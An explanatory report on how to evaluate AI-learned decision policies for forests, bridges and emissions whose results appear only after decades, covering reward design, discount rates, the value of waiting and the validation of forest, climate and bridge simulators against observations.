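# Validating AI decision policies whose consequences only become observable decades later

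## Why a delay of decades defeats ordinary testing

A decision policy is a rule that maps what a manager knows at each moment to an action. People write some policies down, such as the common rule among US bridge agencies of rehabilitating any component whose condition rating has dropped to 4 or lower on a scale from 0 to 9. AI systems can also learn policies, and researchers have trained them to decide when to thin a forest, repair a bridge or flush a sewer. For forests and bridges, the results of a decision may take several decades to appear, so a forest owner or highway agency has to decide whether to trust the system before anyone can see how its decisions turned out.

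The usual way to learn a policy is reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, list three sources for this experience: the real world, historical records, or a simulator (a computer model that predicts how a forest, structure or climate responds to actions). One of their examples is a program that learned 49 Atari video games over millions of decisions and played most of them about as well as a professional.

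It is easy to check a game-playing policy by having it play new games and recording its scores. This test depends on four conditions that do not hold for a forest: a game ends in minutes, its rules stay the same from training to test, nothing outside the game affects the score, and losing does no harm.

### Three decisions and their delays

Every few years, a forester has to decide whether to thin a stand (a patch of trees managed as one unit), fell it or leave it alone. Thinning removes some trees so that the rest grow better. The rotation, which is the time between one final felling and the next, determines how long it takes before anyone can measure what a whole course of management produced. *Socio-ecological implications of modifying rotation lengths in forestry* (Roberge, Laudon and colleagues, 2016) gives economically optimal rotations of 60 to 120 years in boreal Fennoscandia, and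 typical rotations of about 60 to 80 years for spruce in southern Sweden. Lodgepole pine on the eastern slopes of the Canadian Rockies commonly takes 70 to 150 years, according to *Detecting Compensatory Growth in Silviculture Trials*. New Zealand's pine plantations had shorter rotations of 25 to 30 years in the 1990s, which is still most of a working life.

A bridge engineer faces a yearly choice that runs from doing nothing, through maintenance and repair, to replacing the structure. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained a policy for this choice on steel girders, and their deterioration figures give an idea of the delay. Their model has four condition states. In any year an untreated foot of girder has a 6.19% chance of slipping from the best state to the second, then 6.44% from the second to the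 third, and 11.12% from the third to the worst. The average wait at each step is one divided by the yearly chance:

1/0.0619 + 1/0.0644 + 1/0.1112 ≈ 16 + 16 + 9 ≈ 41 years.

If an agency skips maintenance on a new bridge, the full consequence appears on average four decades later. The delay may well grow, since the US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Service Life Design for Bridges* aims for structures that stay in service for 100 years or more.

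The third decision is the choice of an emissions path, meaning how much greenhouse gas a country, or the world, will emit in each coming year. The historical record gives a sense of how fast the climate changes. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) cites a rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 295 parts per million in 1900 to about 390 in 2010, and a warming of 0.95 °C in Europe over the twentieth century. Temperatures under two emissions paths separate slowly, over decades, and only one path can be tried because there is only one atmosphere.

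The feedback delay is the time between an action and when someone can observe its result. The horizon is the period, or number of decisions, over which the evaluator counts a policy's results. An inspector can see within a year or two whether a repair improved a girder, so the feedback delay for that result is short. But comparing the cost of a whole repair schedule with the alternatives requires counting costs over the full horizon, which Moayyedi and Yang set at 200 years.

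### Few trials ever finish

A forester who plants a stand with an 80-year rotation on the first day of a 40-year career will retire when it is half grown, without seeing a trial through from planting to felling. An institution does only slightly better: if it planted its first stand in 1870, when systematic forest experiments were starting in Central Europe, it would have completed one rotation by 2026 and would finish a second in 2030.

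One of the oldest of those experiments has produced little evidence in a century and a half. Zhou, Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees*, describe a thinning trial in a German beech stand that dates from 1822. Foresters laid out three plots in 1870/71, leaving one unthinned, thinning one moderately and one heavily. They have since thinned the two managed plots 12 times. In 2020 the plots still held 138, 70 and 40 trees respectively, and the average stem in the heavily thinned plot had grown about twice as fast as in the unthinned one. The growth result is clear, but it comes from one plot per treatment, one species and one site, and the trees were still standing. Many trials end sooner. The Canadian Forest Service has set up dozens of field studies of lodgepole pine since 1938 and has discontinued most of them.

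Running many trials at once helps a good deal with chance differences between forest stands, but it is still only one round of learning. If an agency put a thousand stands under a new policy today, it would have a thousand results in 80 years, all from the same run of weather and timber prices. Trial and error needs many rounds, with each attempt correcting the last, and ten rounds would take 800 years.

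A quicker design is to start the policy today in stands of every age, so that some reach felling soon. But the older stands grew up under the old management, so their results reflect a mixture of the old management and the new policy. Roberge and colleagues say that measuring the effect of rotation length on biodiversity would need stands of different ages with a similar origin, and that few studies directly test how specific rotation lengths affect anything other than wood.

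Simulators are attractive because they remove this limit. In *BoreaRL*, Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) trained forest policies on 300,000 simulated years, in 6,000 runs of 50 years each. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints*, Fard and Yuan (2025) trained a sewer-maintenance policy on 5,000 five-year runs in about 391 seconds, or 64 simulated years per second. A town could also use the sewer policy and check the outcome five years later. The outcome of a forest policy takes decades to observe, so everything known about the policy's quality depends on how well the simulator matches a real forest, and that match has to be checked separately.

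### Conditions change while the trial runs

Even if a trial finishes, its result describes the conditions in which the trees grew, and those conditions may no longer exist. Pretzsch and colleagues compared long-running plots in Central Europe with the yield tables that foresters use to predict growth. They found that stands of spruce and beech were adding volume 10 to 30% faster in 2000 than in 1960. Growth and standing stock after 1960 exceeded the tables' ranges by 50 to 100%. They concluded that the tables and many traditional guidelines were becoming obsolete. A forester who still thinned heavily by the old guidelines could leave a stand too sparse to use its new growth potential.

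*Forest growth in Europe shows diverging large regional trends* (Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2023) covers more ground than the earlier work, with 642 plots across the continent, and finds a less uniform pattern. On average, a 40-year-old stand in 2015 grew about 1.5 times as much as a stand of the same age in 1900. For Scots pine, though, the study's model estimates that growth between 1975 and 2015 rose 67% in a zone that is mostly Norway and Sweden and fell 21% in the southwest. If a thinning policy did well in both regions in 1975, that would be no particular reason to expect it to do well in both today.

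The same problem can affect managers who get feedback every year. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck-hunting quotas since 1995 through a cycle of monitoring and revision. Chapman and colleagues report that climate change, which the population model leaves out, is beginning to limit how far the method applies.

### Other causes mix with the policy's effect

Over 80 years, many things besides management affect a forest stand, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to say what the policy contributed. For example, *Seeing the Forest Despite the Trees* (Crowley, Nelson and Poole, 2012) attributes British Columbia's mountain pine beetle epidemic to a shortage of cold winters and to the large number of old trees left standing by years of fire suppression. The beetle had destroyed more than half of the province's harvestable pine in 15 years. The suppression policy presumably looked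 like a success for a long time. We cannot tell from the dead trees alone how much of the loss was due to that policy and how much to the mild winters.

Even careful measurement leaves room for doubt about causes. The European growth studies used unthinned or lightly thinned plots to exclude the effects of forest management. In 2014 Pretzsch and colleagues named rising temperature and longer growing seasons as the main contributors to faster growth. The 2023 study, however, concluded that climate was probably not the main driver across large areas of Western, Central and Eastern Europe, and that nitrogen deposited from the air might be masking climate's effect.

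The problem is worse in ordinary records, because they also reflect the managers' own choices. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the records, usually human practice, and the target policy is the new one whose results someone wants to estimate. If foresters tended to thin their most fertile stands hardest, the records will show heavy thinning alongside fast growth whether or not thinning caused it. A target policy trained on those records could learn to thin poor stands heavily, even though thinning might not make them grow faster.

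### Damage may be permanent by the time it shows

The delay matters more because managers often cannot reverse a bad decision by the time they notice it. In the northern forests that Dsouza and colleagues simulate, the choice of species and planting density affects how much heat reaches the frozen ground, and thawed permafrost often does not recover. For that reason, their reward counts heat flowing into the frozen layer 2.5 times as much as heat flowing out. Similarly, postponing preservation work on a bridge can mean that it has to be replaced instead of repaired.

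The problem grows when an owner applies a policy widely. In a forest with equal areas of every age and an 80-year rotation, the owner fells and replants one eightieth of the area each year. If the owner adopts a new planting policy everywhere, half of the forest will have been planted under it after 40 years, and none of those stands will be ready to fell. By the time the first of them is felled, after 80 years, the policy will have shaped every stand. Long rotations also leave few chances to correct mistakes, since, as Roberge and colleagues point out, a manager can change the planted tree stock only when a stand regenerates.

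### How far AI policies are in use

The long-horizon AI policies described here are research systems, trained and tested in simulators. *DigiForest* (Camurri, Tomelleri and colleagues, 2026) describes the forestry system that has gone furthest into the field, a European project that has tested walking robots, drones and a 4.5-tonne autonomous harvester in forests in Finland, the UK and Switzerland. Its AI maps and measures trees and steers machines. For the long term, the project uses a growth simulator that runs about 100 years ahead under management strategies the researchers worked out with the local forester. A human operator chooses the intervention, authorises the cut and starts it. Dsouza and colleagues' system does learn a long-term policy, but they say it is not ready for deployment and would first need calibration against field data and expert review.

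For bridges, agencies still rely on written triggers. California's transport department, for instance, developed a bridge health index and flags a bridge for major work when it falls below 70. Moayyedi and Yang think learned policies have not displaced such rules in large part because neural networks are opaque, so officials cannot inspect or adjust them. They therefore trained a policy that they could prune to one line, which is roughly to repair the girders when less than about 70% of their length is in the best condition, and otherwise do light maintenance. In simulation, the rule cost about 3.5% more than a full neural network. Its advantage is that an engineer can read and challenge it, but the comparison was made entirely within a model whose repair costs and effects the researchers had assumed. Fard and Yuan used data from an Ontario municipality in their sewer study, but they also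 tested their policy only in simulation.

Using AI to choose emissions paths seems further off. Chapman and colleagues mention that others have proposed managing climate mitigation through repeated learning, and that a training simulator could describe a changing climate. Governments set their emissions targets through political decisions informed by climate models.

Evaluators of such a policy first state what it should achieve and by when, then check the simulator and test the policy inside it. Old records and early measurements can then add real-world evidence before a staged deployment and decades of monitoring. The later sections also discuss general-purpose AI agents that pursue distant goals, which raise much the same questions.

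## Stating what the policy is supposed to achieve, and by when

The claim that an AI system manages a forest well is too vague to test. An evaluator needs a claim specific enough to be proved false, and needs it in writing, because the people who check it in 80 years will not be the people who made it. A written claim also stops an owner from later redefining the goal as whatever went well.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template that developers fill in before deployment and keep revising afterwards. Developers state the system's goal and planning horizon, their reasons for preferring a learned policy to a hand-designed one, the measures that make up the reward, other measures that should be monitored, and the standards the system must meet. The worked examples are a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and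 traffic control, where feedback comes quickly. Gilbert and colleagues expect the template to be most useful where actions have "clear and automatic results", a description that fits tree planting poorly. A forest policy needs much the same entries, plus a date for each outcome.

### What the claim has to contain

Before any test, the policy's owner should settle the policy and the rule for updating it, the outcomes that count, the time horizon, the alternative to compare it with, and the result that would count as failure.

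The update rule matters because developers often retrain a learned policy on new data. If an owner retrains every five years, 16 versions will manage a stand over an 80-year rotation, and today's tests cover only one of them. The owner could freeze the policy, but then couldn't correct it. If the policy will be retrained, the claim has to cover the whole procedure: who retrains it, on what data, how often, and which checks a new version must pass. Gilbert and colleagues ask developers to justify the retraining schedule and to log every change with the reason for it.

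The choice of outcomes can reverse the recommendation. In *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (2017), McGregor, Houtman and colleagues simulated 100 years of lightning fires in part of an Oregon national forest, with a policy that either suppressed each fire or let it burn. They searched for the best policy under four sets of priorities, each meant to approximate an interest group. For timber companies, assumed to care about harvests and firefighting costs, the best policy let almost all fires burn. For home owners, assumed to care about smoke and recreation, it suppressed about 80% of them. The forest and the simulator were the same in both cases, so the best fire policy depends on whose outcomes count.

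The evaluation period has to be long enough to include harm that a policy could otherwise postpone beyond it. A bridge management policy judged over 20 years can score well by skipping maintenance, because the full damage usually appears later.

The fairest alternative to compare a policy with is usually what managers do now, or the best simple rule available. In forest simulations by Dsouza and colleagues, a fixed rule of steering each stand towards 1,000 stems per hectare had a combined score of 4.3, while three learned policies scored 1.7, 4.7 and 8.5. An evaluator who compared the learned policies only with leaving the density alone, which scored −2.5, would have passed all three, including the one that did worse than the fixed rule.

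The failure threshold should also compare the policy with the alternative. Otherwise a poor policy could meet a fixed volume target only because trees everywhere were growing faster, as they did in Central Europe. For example, the policy could count as failing if its stands hold at least 10% less wood at age 40 than similar stands under the current guidelines. The owner would then have to keep some stands under those guidelines.

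The threshold must also be larger than the differences that chance produces. McGregor and colleagues ran each of their best policies through the full simulator at least 50 times and found a clear winner only for the home owners. For the other groups, 50 simulated centuries were not enough to show which policy was best. A real forest provides one century, although it may contain many stands. If an owner sets the threshold at a 2% shortfall and chance alone often produces 5%, crossing the threshold will be weak evidence against the policy.

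### When each result becomes visible

The owner can then sort the outcomes by the year they become observable. The table does this for an invented boreal stand with an 80-year rotation. The table's age bands up to year 40 follow the classes in Dsouza and colleagues' simulator.

| Years after planting | What someone can measure | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Seedling survival, species mix, planting cost | Nearly everything the owner planted for |
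| 6–20 | Height, density, early damage | Response to thinning, timber quality |
| 21–40 | Volume growth, income from a first thinning | How an older stand withstands storms and insects |
| 41–79 | Later thinning income, losses to fire, storms and insects, carbon stored so far | Value of the final harvest |
| 80 | Volume and price of the final harvest | Condition of the site for the next stand |
| After 80 | Regrowth, any lasting thaw of frozen ground | Effects on later rotations |

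Each row can have its own failure threshold. If most of the seedlings die in the first five years, the owner can reject the planting policy without waiting for the harvest. Good survival does not confirm the policy, because most of the value and risk depend on the outcomes in later rows. The owner needs separate evidence that an early measurement is linked to a late outcome before using it as a surrogate (a predictor of that outcome).

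Someone also has to measure the results that are due late. Gilbert and colleagues' template has entries for the organisation responsible for the system and the schedule for revisiting the document. For a result due in 80 years, that organisation has to be one that is likely to exist then, with money for the work.

### How a goal becomes a reward

The developer must also turn the chosen outcomes into a reward that the program can maximise. BoreaRL, Dsouza and colleagues' system for northern forests, shows how much judgement this takes. Once per simulated year, the policy chooses one of 25 actions. Each action combines a change in tree density (−100, −50, 0, +50 or +100 stems per hectare) with a conifer share (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). The simulator then runs a year of weather and returns two rewards, each between −1 and 1.

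The carbon reward rises with the carbon gained that year, with penalties for such things as overcrowding. The thaw reward depends on the heat that flows out of the deep, frozen ground (cooling) and into it (warming), in megajoules per square metre:

thaw reward = (cooling − 2.5 × warming) / 40

Suppose the ground loses 20 units of heat over the year and gains 10. It has cooled on balance, but the reward is (20 − 25)/40 = −0.125 because warming counts 2.5 times as much as cooling. With equal weights, the reward would be +0.25. The factor of 2.5 is a precaution, and someone else could reasonably defend 1.5 or 5. The choice affects the trained policy, which allowed about 5 megajoules of warming with equal weights and about 0.1 with the heavier penalty.

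The reward is therefore a judgement about the far future, which the developers made before training the program. They had to decide how much more a thaw would harm people than an equal amount of cooling would help them, though most of those people will live after the simulated period. Losses after the 50 simulated years do not count towards the score, even though many boreal rotations last longer.

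A well-chosen reward may still be hard to learn from. A policy improved quickly when the researchers rewarded it only for carbon, but hardly improved when they rewarded it only for preventing thaw, whether it trained on one site or many. They explain that carbon gains soon show up as growth, while the effect on frozen ground is delayed and noisy, and that the heavy penalty on warming makes learning harder. The thaw-focused policies kept fewer trees, with 1,000 to 1,020 stems per hectare compared with 1,280 for the carbon-focused ones. The researchers warn that this difference may only reflect the failure to learn, rather than sensible caution.

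Other BoreaRL policies took the weights as an input, so that a manager could ask for more carbon or more permafrost protection. One of them scored −0.2 on thaw with all the weight on thaw, but 4.2 with 60% of the weight on carbon. An evaluator therefore cannot use the objective developers gave a policy to infer what it will protect, and has to measure each outcome separately.

The most successful policy scored 7.8 on thaw when thaw was the only objective given weight. But its training procedure skipped many sites, which were further south on average and had about 16 times the potential warming of those it kept. This is a legitimate way to train, and the researchers openly present it as a simple baseline. Still, a forest owner would want to be told which sites the claim covers, since permafrost is in most danger at the skipped ones.

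BoreaRL's training settings also include a judgement about how much later rewards should count. Two of the three algorithms that took the weights as an input multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each year of delay, so a reward in year 50 counted about 61% as much as the same reward in year 1. The third counted all years equally.

### How much a result in 80 years counts

Economists call this reduction discounting. To find the present value of a future benefit, they divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. For a benefit of 1 in 80 years:

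- at 1% a year, 1/1.01^80 ≈ 0.45
- at 3% a year, 1/1.03^80 ≈ 0.09

At a 3% discount rate, a policy that saves 10 units of value today but destroys 100 at the final harvest still has a positive net value. Over such long periods, the choice of rate can matter more than anything the simulator predicts.

Economists have disagreed sharply about the discount rate. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) describes the two best-known positions in the climate debate, Nicholas Stern's central rate of 1.4% and William Nordhaus's long-term rate of 4.5%. By the formula above, a benefit in 80 years is worth 0.33 of its value today at Stern's rate and 0.03 at Nordhaus's, an elevenfold difference.

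Much of the argument concerns the terms of a formula known as the Ramsey Rule:

r = δ + ηg

δ is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit loses weight merely because it comes later. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Their product, ηg, is the wealth effect, which reflects that an extra pound will do less for our descendants than for us if they are richer than we are.

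The main argument for a low rate is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, which makes δ zero. Uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate, because what we leave to future people will be especially valuable if they turn out to be poor. One argument for a high rate is that, if growth continues, a low one would require poorer people today to make sacrifices for richer people later. Another is that money spent on a forest could have earned a return elsewhere, and a project that earns less than the alternative may leave future people worse off. I find no way to settle with data whether welfare should count equally across time, since that is a question of fairness, but forecasts of growth and returns can at least be checked.

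Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on discounting. Their recommended rates ran from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%, but 92% were comfortable with a rate between 1% and 3%. Even that narrower range is wide for a forester, because its two ends produce the 0.45 and the 0.09 above.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) show how a government might choose a discount rate. Advising the UK finance ministry, they took δ as 0.5%, η as 1.25 and g as 1.5%, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the possibility of rare economic disasters. That gives 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, expert opinion and international guidelines. They then added 1 percentage point for the risk of an ordinary public project. The resulting 3% applies for the first 30 years, falling to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76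 to 125.

Official discount rates can change several times within one forest rotation. The UK government lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in autumn 2026 (University of York, 2026). In the United States, the Biden administration replaced rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2% in 2023, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The US government withdrew the 2023 guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. A benefit received in 80 years is worth 0.21 of its value today at a 2% rate and 0.004 at 7%, so a forest policy could pass under one administration and fail under the next even if the evidence about its effects had not changed.

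The written claim should therefore give the discount rate and show the undiscounted results by decade. Freeman and Groom recommend showing results this way for projects that affect several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. They advise against repeating the calculation at other rates because they think a government should have a single best view of social welfare. But when comparing two AI policies, it seems useful to know whether a small change in the rate would reverse their ranking.

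They also recommend accounting for environmental scarcity in the estimated benefits rather than in the discount rate. At a 3% discount rate, a unit of intact permafrost in 80 years is worth about 0.46 times as much as a unit today if society's valuation of it rises by 2% a year, and 0.09 times as much if the valuation stays flat.

### When waiting is worth more than acting

A present value does not show whether a decision can be reversed. Suppose an owner is considering a large planting that would be practically impossible to undo. It has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 100, both in present value.

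Plant now: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

Planting beats never planting, so a simple comparison of the two favours going ahead. But suppose that waiting ten years would reveal which case holds, and that the delay would cut the gain to 80. The owner would then plant only in the good case:

Wait, then decide: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0 = 48

Waiting reduces the gain but avoids the loss, so it is worth 28 more than acting now. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work Claude Henry published the same year. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* uses that term for the extra 28.

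Waiting is better here only because the owner learns which case holds. If the ten years revealed nothing and the owner planted anyway, the expected value would be 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = 8, which is 12 less than planting at once. Learning which case holds raises the 8 to 48, a gain of 40, and subtracting the 12 lost to delay leaves a net advantage of 28. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses the term quasi-option value only for the value of learning once the owner has decided to wait, which is 40 here. Planting at once would be better only if the probability of the good case were above about 83%.

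An AI policy trained in a simulator where waiting never brings new information has no reason to wait for it. The 48 is available only if someone will examine the evidence in ten years and has the authority to act on it, so the value of waiting depends partly on the update rule.

Waiting can do permanent damage too. According to the OECD chapter, climate policy is irreversible in two ways, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and warming that occurs during a delay can no longer be prevented. In the planting example, waiting stops being the better choice if damage to the site in the meantime exceeds 28, for instance because frozen ground thaws without tree cover.

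Few studies have measured how much the value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. The study found that the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the implied cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of the average amount respondents would pay for the improvement.

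## Checking the simulator against what happened

After writing down the claim, the evaluator can check the simulator behind it. Modellers call several different checks "validation", and some give much weaker evidence than others.

### From checking the code to forecasting the future

The most basic check is whether the code does what its programmers intended. They can run it on a problem simple enough to solve exactly by hand and look for a mismatch between the two answers, which would reveal a mistake. If the answers agree, the computer is solving the equations correctly, but the equations may still describe a forest badly.

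Calibration means adjusting the uncertain numbers in a model, such as how fast spruce grows on poor soil, until the output fits the measurements. A good fit to those measurements is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the modellers adjusted it to produce that fit.

A hindcast runs the model over a past period and compares the output with what people observed then. The comparison is a better test if the modellers did not calibrate the model on the same observations, but this is hard to ensure. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes hydrologists who divide their records in two, calibrate a groundwater model on one part and test it on the other. The model usually fits the second part poorly, so they adjust it again, and the second part becomes calibration data as well. Climate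 hindcasts are not always independent of calibration either, according to *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020). Even careful modellers already know that the twentieth century warmed, so they are unlikely to keep a version of the model that shows it cooling.

A forecast published before the event is the strongest test, because nobody can adjust a model to fit a measurement that does not exist yet, and publication makes failed forecasts harder to forget. However, by the time anyone can score a 40-year forecast, modellers have usually replaced the model that produced it. A good score therefore supports the science that the old and new versions share more than it supports the current software. An owner who adopts an AI policy today could still keep a frozen copy of the simulator and publish its forecasts for each decade under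 both the new policy and the current guidelines.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof requires a closed system, in which the modelers know and include everything that affects the result. Mathematical proofs are closed in this sense, but forests and aquifers are not. A groundwater model, for example, needs values for how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but geologists measure this at only a few points and at a much smaller scale than the model uses. The measurements also depend on assumptions, and something outside the model may change.

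When a prediction fails, the modellers know that something is wrong but may not know which assumption is at fault. A correct prediction is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model predicts that a forest stand will add 5 cubic metres of wood a year, and it does. A different model could have predicted the same growth, and two errors in the first model could have cancelled out. Concluding from the match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Observations can only confirm a model to some degree, and they do so better when they are numerous and varied. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas.

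Hydrologists have audited groundwater models by going back to see how their predictions turned out. A 1992 review covered five such audits and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, others had not foreseen changes to it, and several had calibrated on records too short to include the full range of natural conditions. Five is a small sample, but short records are likely to be a problem for any model whose forecasts cover a much longer period than its data.

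The usual reply is that a model can be fit for a purpose without being true. *Practice and perspectives in the validation of resource management models* (Eker, Rovenskaya and colleagues, 2018) defines validation as judging a model's performance and its suitability for its intended use. A forest owner choosing between two thinning policies needs a simulator that ranks them correctly. If it overestimates growth by 10% under both, it will still rank them correctly by volume. People can also test fitness for purpose, once they have specified the quantity, the region, the time horizon and the largest acceptable error.

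The weakness of this reply is that someone has to choose the standard, and may choose one the model already meets. Oreskes and colleagues discuss nuclear-waste researchers who wanted models "adequate" for showing compliance with federal rules, which leaves open whether the rules were adequate. Evaluators also have to infer a model's fitness for an 80-year purpose from much shorter tests. Still, the two positions overlap, since Oreskes and colleagues also recommend judging a model as a matter of degree, by comparing it with data and other models.

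Eker and colleagues surveyed 164 people who work with models. 79% agreed that the most important criterion for a model's validity is its usefulness for a given purpose, and 67% agreed that it is how well the model represents reality, so many agreed with both. 41% took a hindcast's match with historical data as a strong sign that a model could project the future accurately, and 33% disagreed. If a vendor describes a simulator as validated, it is worth asking what the vendor compared with what.

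### Climate projections and the warming that followed

Climate science has the best record of forecasts published in advance. Hausfather and colleagues collected 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They analysed one from 2007 separately, because ten years of later data could not support many conclusions. They compared predicted and observed warming from each projection's publication year to 2017, or to the projection's last year if that came earlier. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

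Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four of the others predicted too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail in two ways, however. The modellers may misjudge how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or they may be right about the climate and wrong about how much people will emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues divided each temperature change by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. They then scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts:

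implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

If forcing rose by 1.8 watts per square metre and temperature rose by 0.9 °C, for instance, the implied response would be 1.85 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The middle scenario of a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues overestimated warming by about 54%, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for this, the scenario was consistent with observations.

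Whether the correction is fair depends on the decision. Someone choosing an emissions path only needs the model to predict what follows from those emissions, so 14 out of 17 is the relevant result. A forester does not choose the world's emissions. If a growth simulator relies on a climate projection that assumed the wrong emissions, the whole error affects the forester's decision, so 10 out of 17 is more relevant.

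The projections were also much better than a forecast of constant temperature, averaging 0.69 on a scale where 0 is no better than that forecast and 1 is perfect. But "consistent" can sometimes mean only that there were too few data to show a difference. For example, the 2001 projection scored 0.81, with an uncertainty range from 0.15 to 0.98.

One of the best scores came partly from luck. J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature, the second highest of the 17, but only 0.41 for the implied response. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell's estimate of climate sensitivity was too high and his estimate of forcing too low, so the errors cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues had warned about this kind of accident, and Hausfather's team could detect it because they checked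 an intermediate step as well as the final temperature.

The comparison covers only global average temperature, which is easier to predict than rainfall in one valley, and only the emissions path the world took. Hansen's low-emissions scenario, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, failed on both measures. Hausfather and colleagues attribute its failure on the second measure to their own method, which works poorly when assumed and actual forcing differ so much. The record therefore gives strong evidence about warming under rising emissions, but much less direct evidence about how accurately models would predict the effect of steep cuts.

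### Forest simulators

Most of Sweden's larger forest owners use a planning system called Heureka. In *Evaluation of growth functions used in the Swedish Forest Planning System Heureka*, Fahlvik, Elfving and Wikström (2014) tested its growth equations in two ways. The first test compared four sets of equations, based on data from the 1970s and 1980s, against 1,711 plots from the national forest inventory, each measured twice, five years apart, between 1999 and 2007. Two sets overestimated growth by about 3%, one overestimated it by about 7% and one underestimated it by about 6%. Fahlvik and colleagues had expected the old equations to predict too little growth, because annual growth in Swedish forests had risen from about 80 million cubic metres around 1970 to about 115 million around 2005.

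The second, longer test compared Heureka's predictions with measurements from 57 sites in a national thinning experiment, where foresters had followed pine and spruce for about 30 years on average. Heureka overestimated growth in basal area (the combined cross-section of the trunks) by 2 to 5% overall. The typical error for a single stand was about 15%, and it did not increase with the length of the prediction. Fahlvik and colleagues concluded that models based on historical data had given reliable predictions up to about 2000.

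These results are encouraging for simulating a rotation, but the test was easier than a real forecast. When a tree died or a forester removed it, the researchers removed it from the simulation too. In the inventory test, they also left out plots where larger trees had died, about 15% of the total. The results therefore show that Heureka predicts the growth of surviving trees well, but they leave out deaths from storms, insects and other causes, which could ruin a long-term policy. Fahlvik and colleagues expect large losses of trees to increase the errors. The test data were also not fully independent, because Heureka's developers had used some of the same plots to calibrate it.

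In *Validation of Forest Vegetation Simulator Model Finds Overprediction of Carbon Growth* (2023), researchers tested the US Forest Service's Forest Vegetation Simulator, which is used across the United States, on 3,024 stands in California that inventory crews had measured twice, about ten years apart. With its standard settings, the simulator overpredicted carbon growth in surviving trees by 27% on average. Two regional versions of the model underpredicted growth by about 10%, while the other two overpredicted it by 22% and 44%. Local calibration might reduce these errors, but many users lack the repeated measurements or tree cores it requires.

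The same simulator passed when the researchers tested the total carbon in each stand, with average predictions within 5% of the measurements. The two results are compatible because ten years of growth is small compared with what was already there. Suppose a stand holds 100 tonnes of carbon and gains 10 in a decade, while the simulator predicts a gain of 12.7:

- error in growth: 12.7 / 10 = 27% too high
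- error in total carbon: 112.7 / 110 = about 2.5% too high

Most of the predicted total is the starting measurement, so a test of totals can make a poor model look accurate. An evaluator should test predicted changes instead. A stand planted on bare ground has no starting stock, so a steady 27% error in growth would become a 27% error in the total, leaving tree deaths aside. The Californian researchers warn that managers who rely on the standard settings may not discover the shortfall for a long time.

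Mahnken, Cailleret and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy, realism and general applicability of European forest models*, compared 13 simulators at nine European stands over periods of 13 to 63 years, without letting the modellers calibrate to individual sites. No simulator predicted every variable accurately at every site. The simulators were better at predicting tree size and basal area than yearly flows of carbon and water. For the net yearly exchange of carbon between forest and air, none was more accurate at any site than the observed average. The average of all the simulators' predictions was more accurate overall than eight of the individual simulators, which is a reason to test a policy in more than one. The researchers supplied the observed weather and the historical thinning, so a real forecast would contain further errors from both.

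### Bridge deterioration

Bridges are easier to study in one respect, because US agencies have inspected them regularly for decades and kept the ratings. In *Regression Model Evaluation for Highway Bridge Component Deterioration*, Lu, Pei and Tolliver (2016) fitted two models of steel-bridge decks in Illinois to ratings from 1994 to 1999, then compared the models' predictions with the ratings for each year from 2000 to 2014. One model used only the bridge's age. The other also used traffic and the load the bridge was designed for, and it fitted the 1990s data better.

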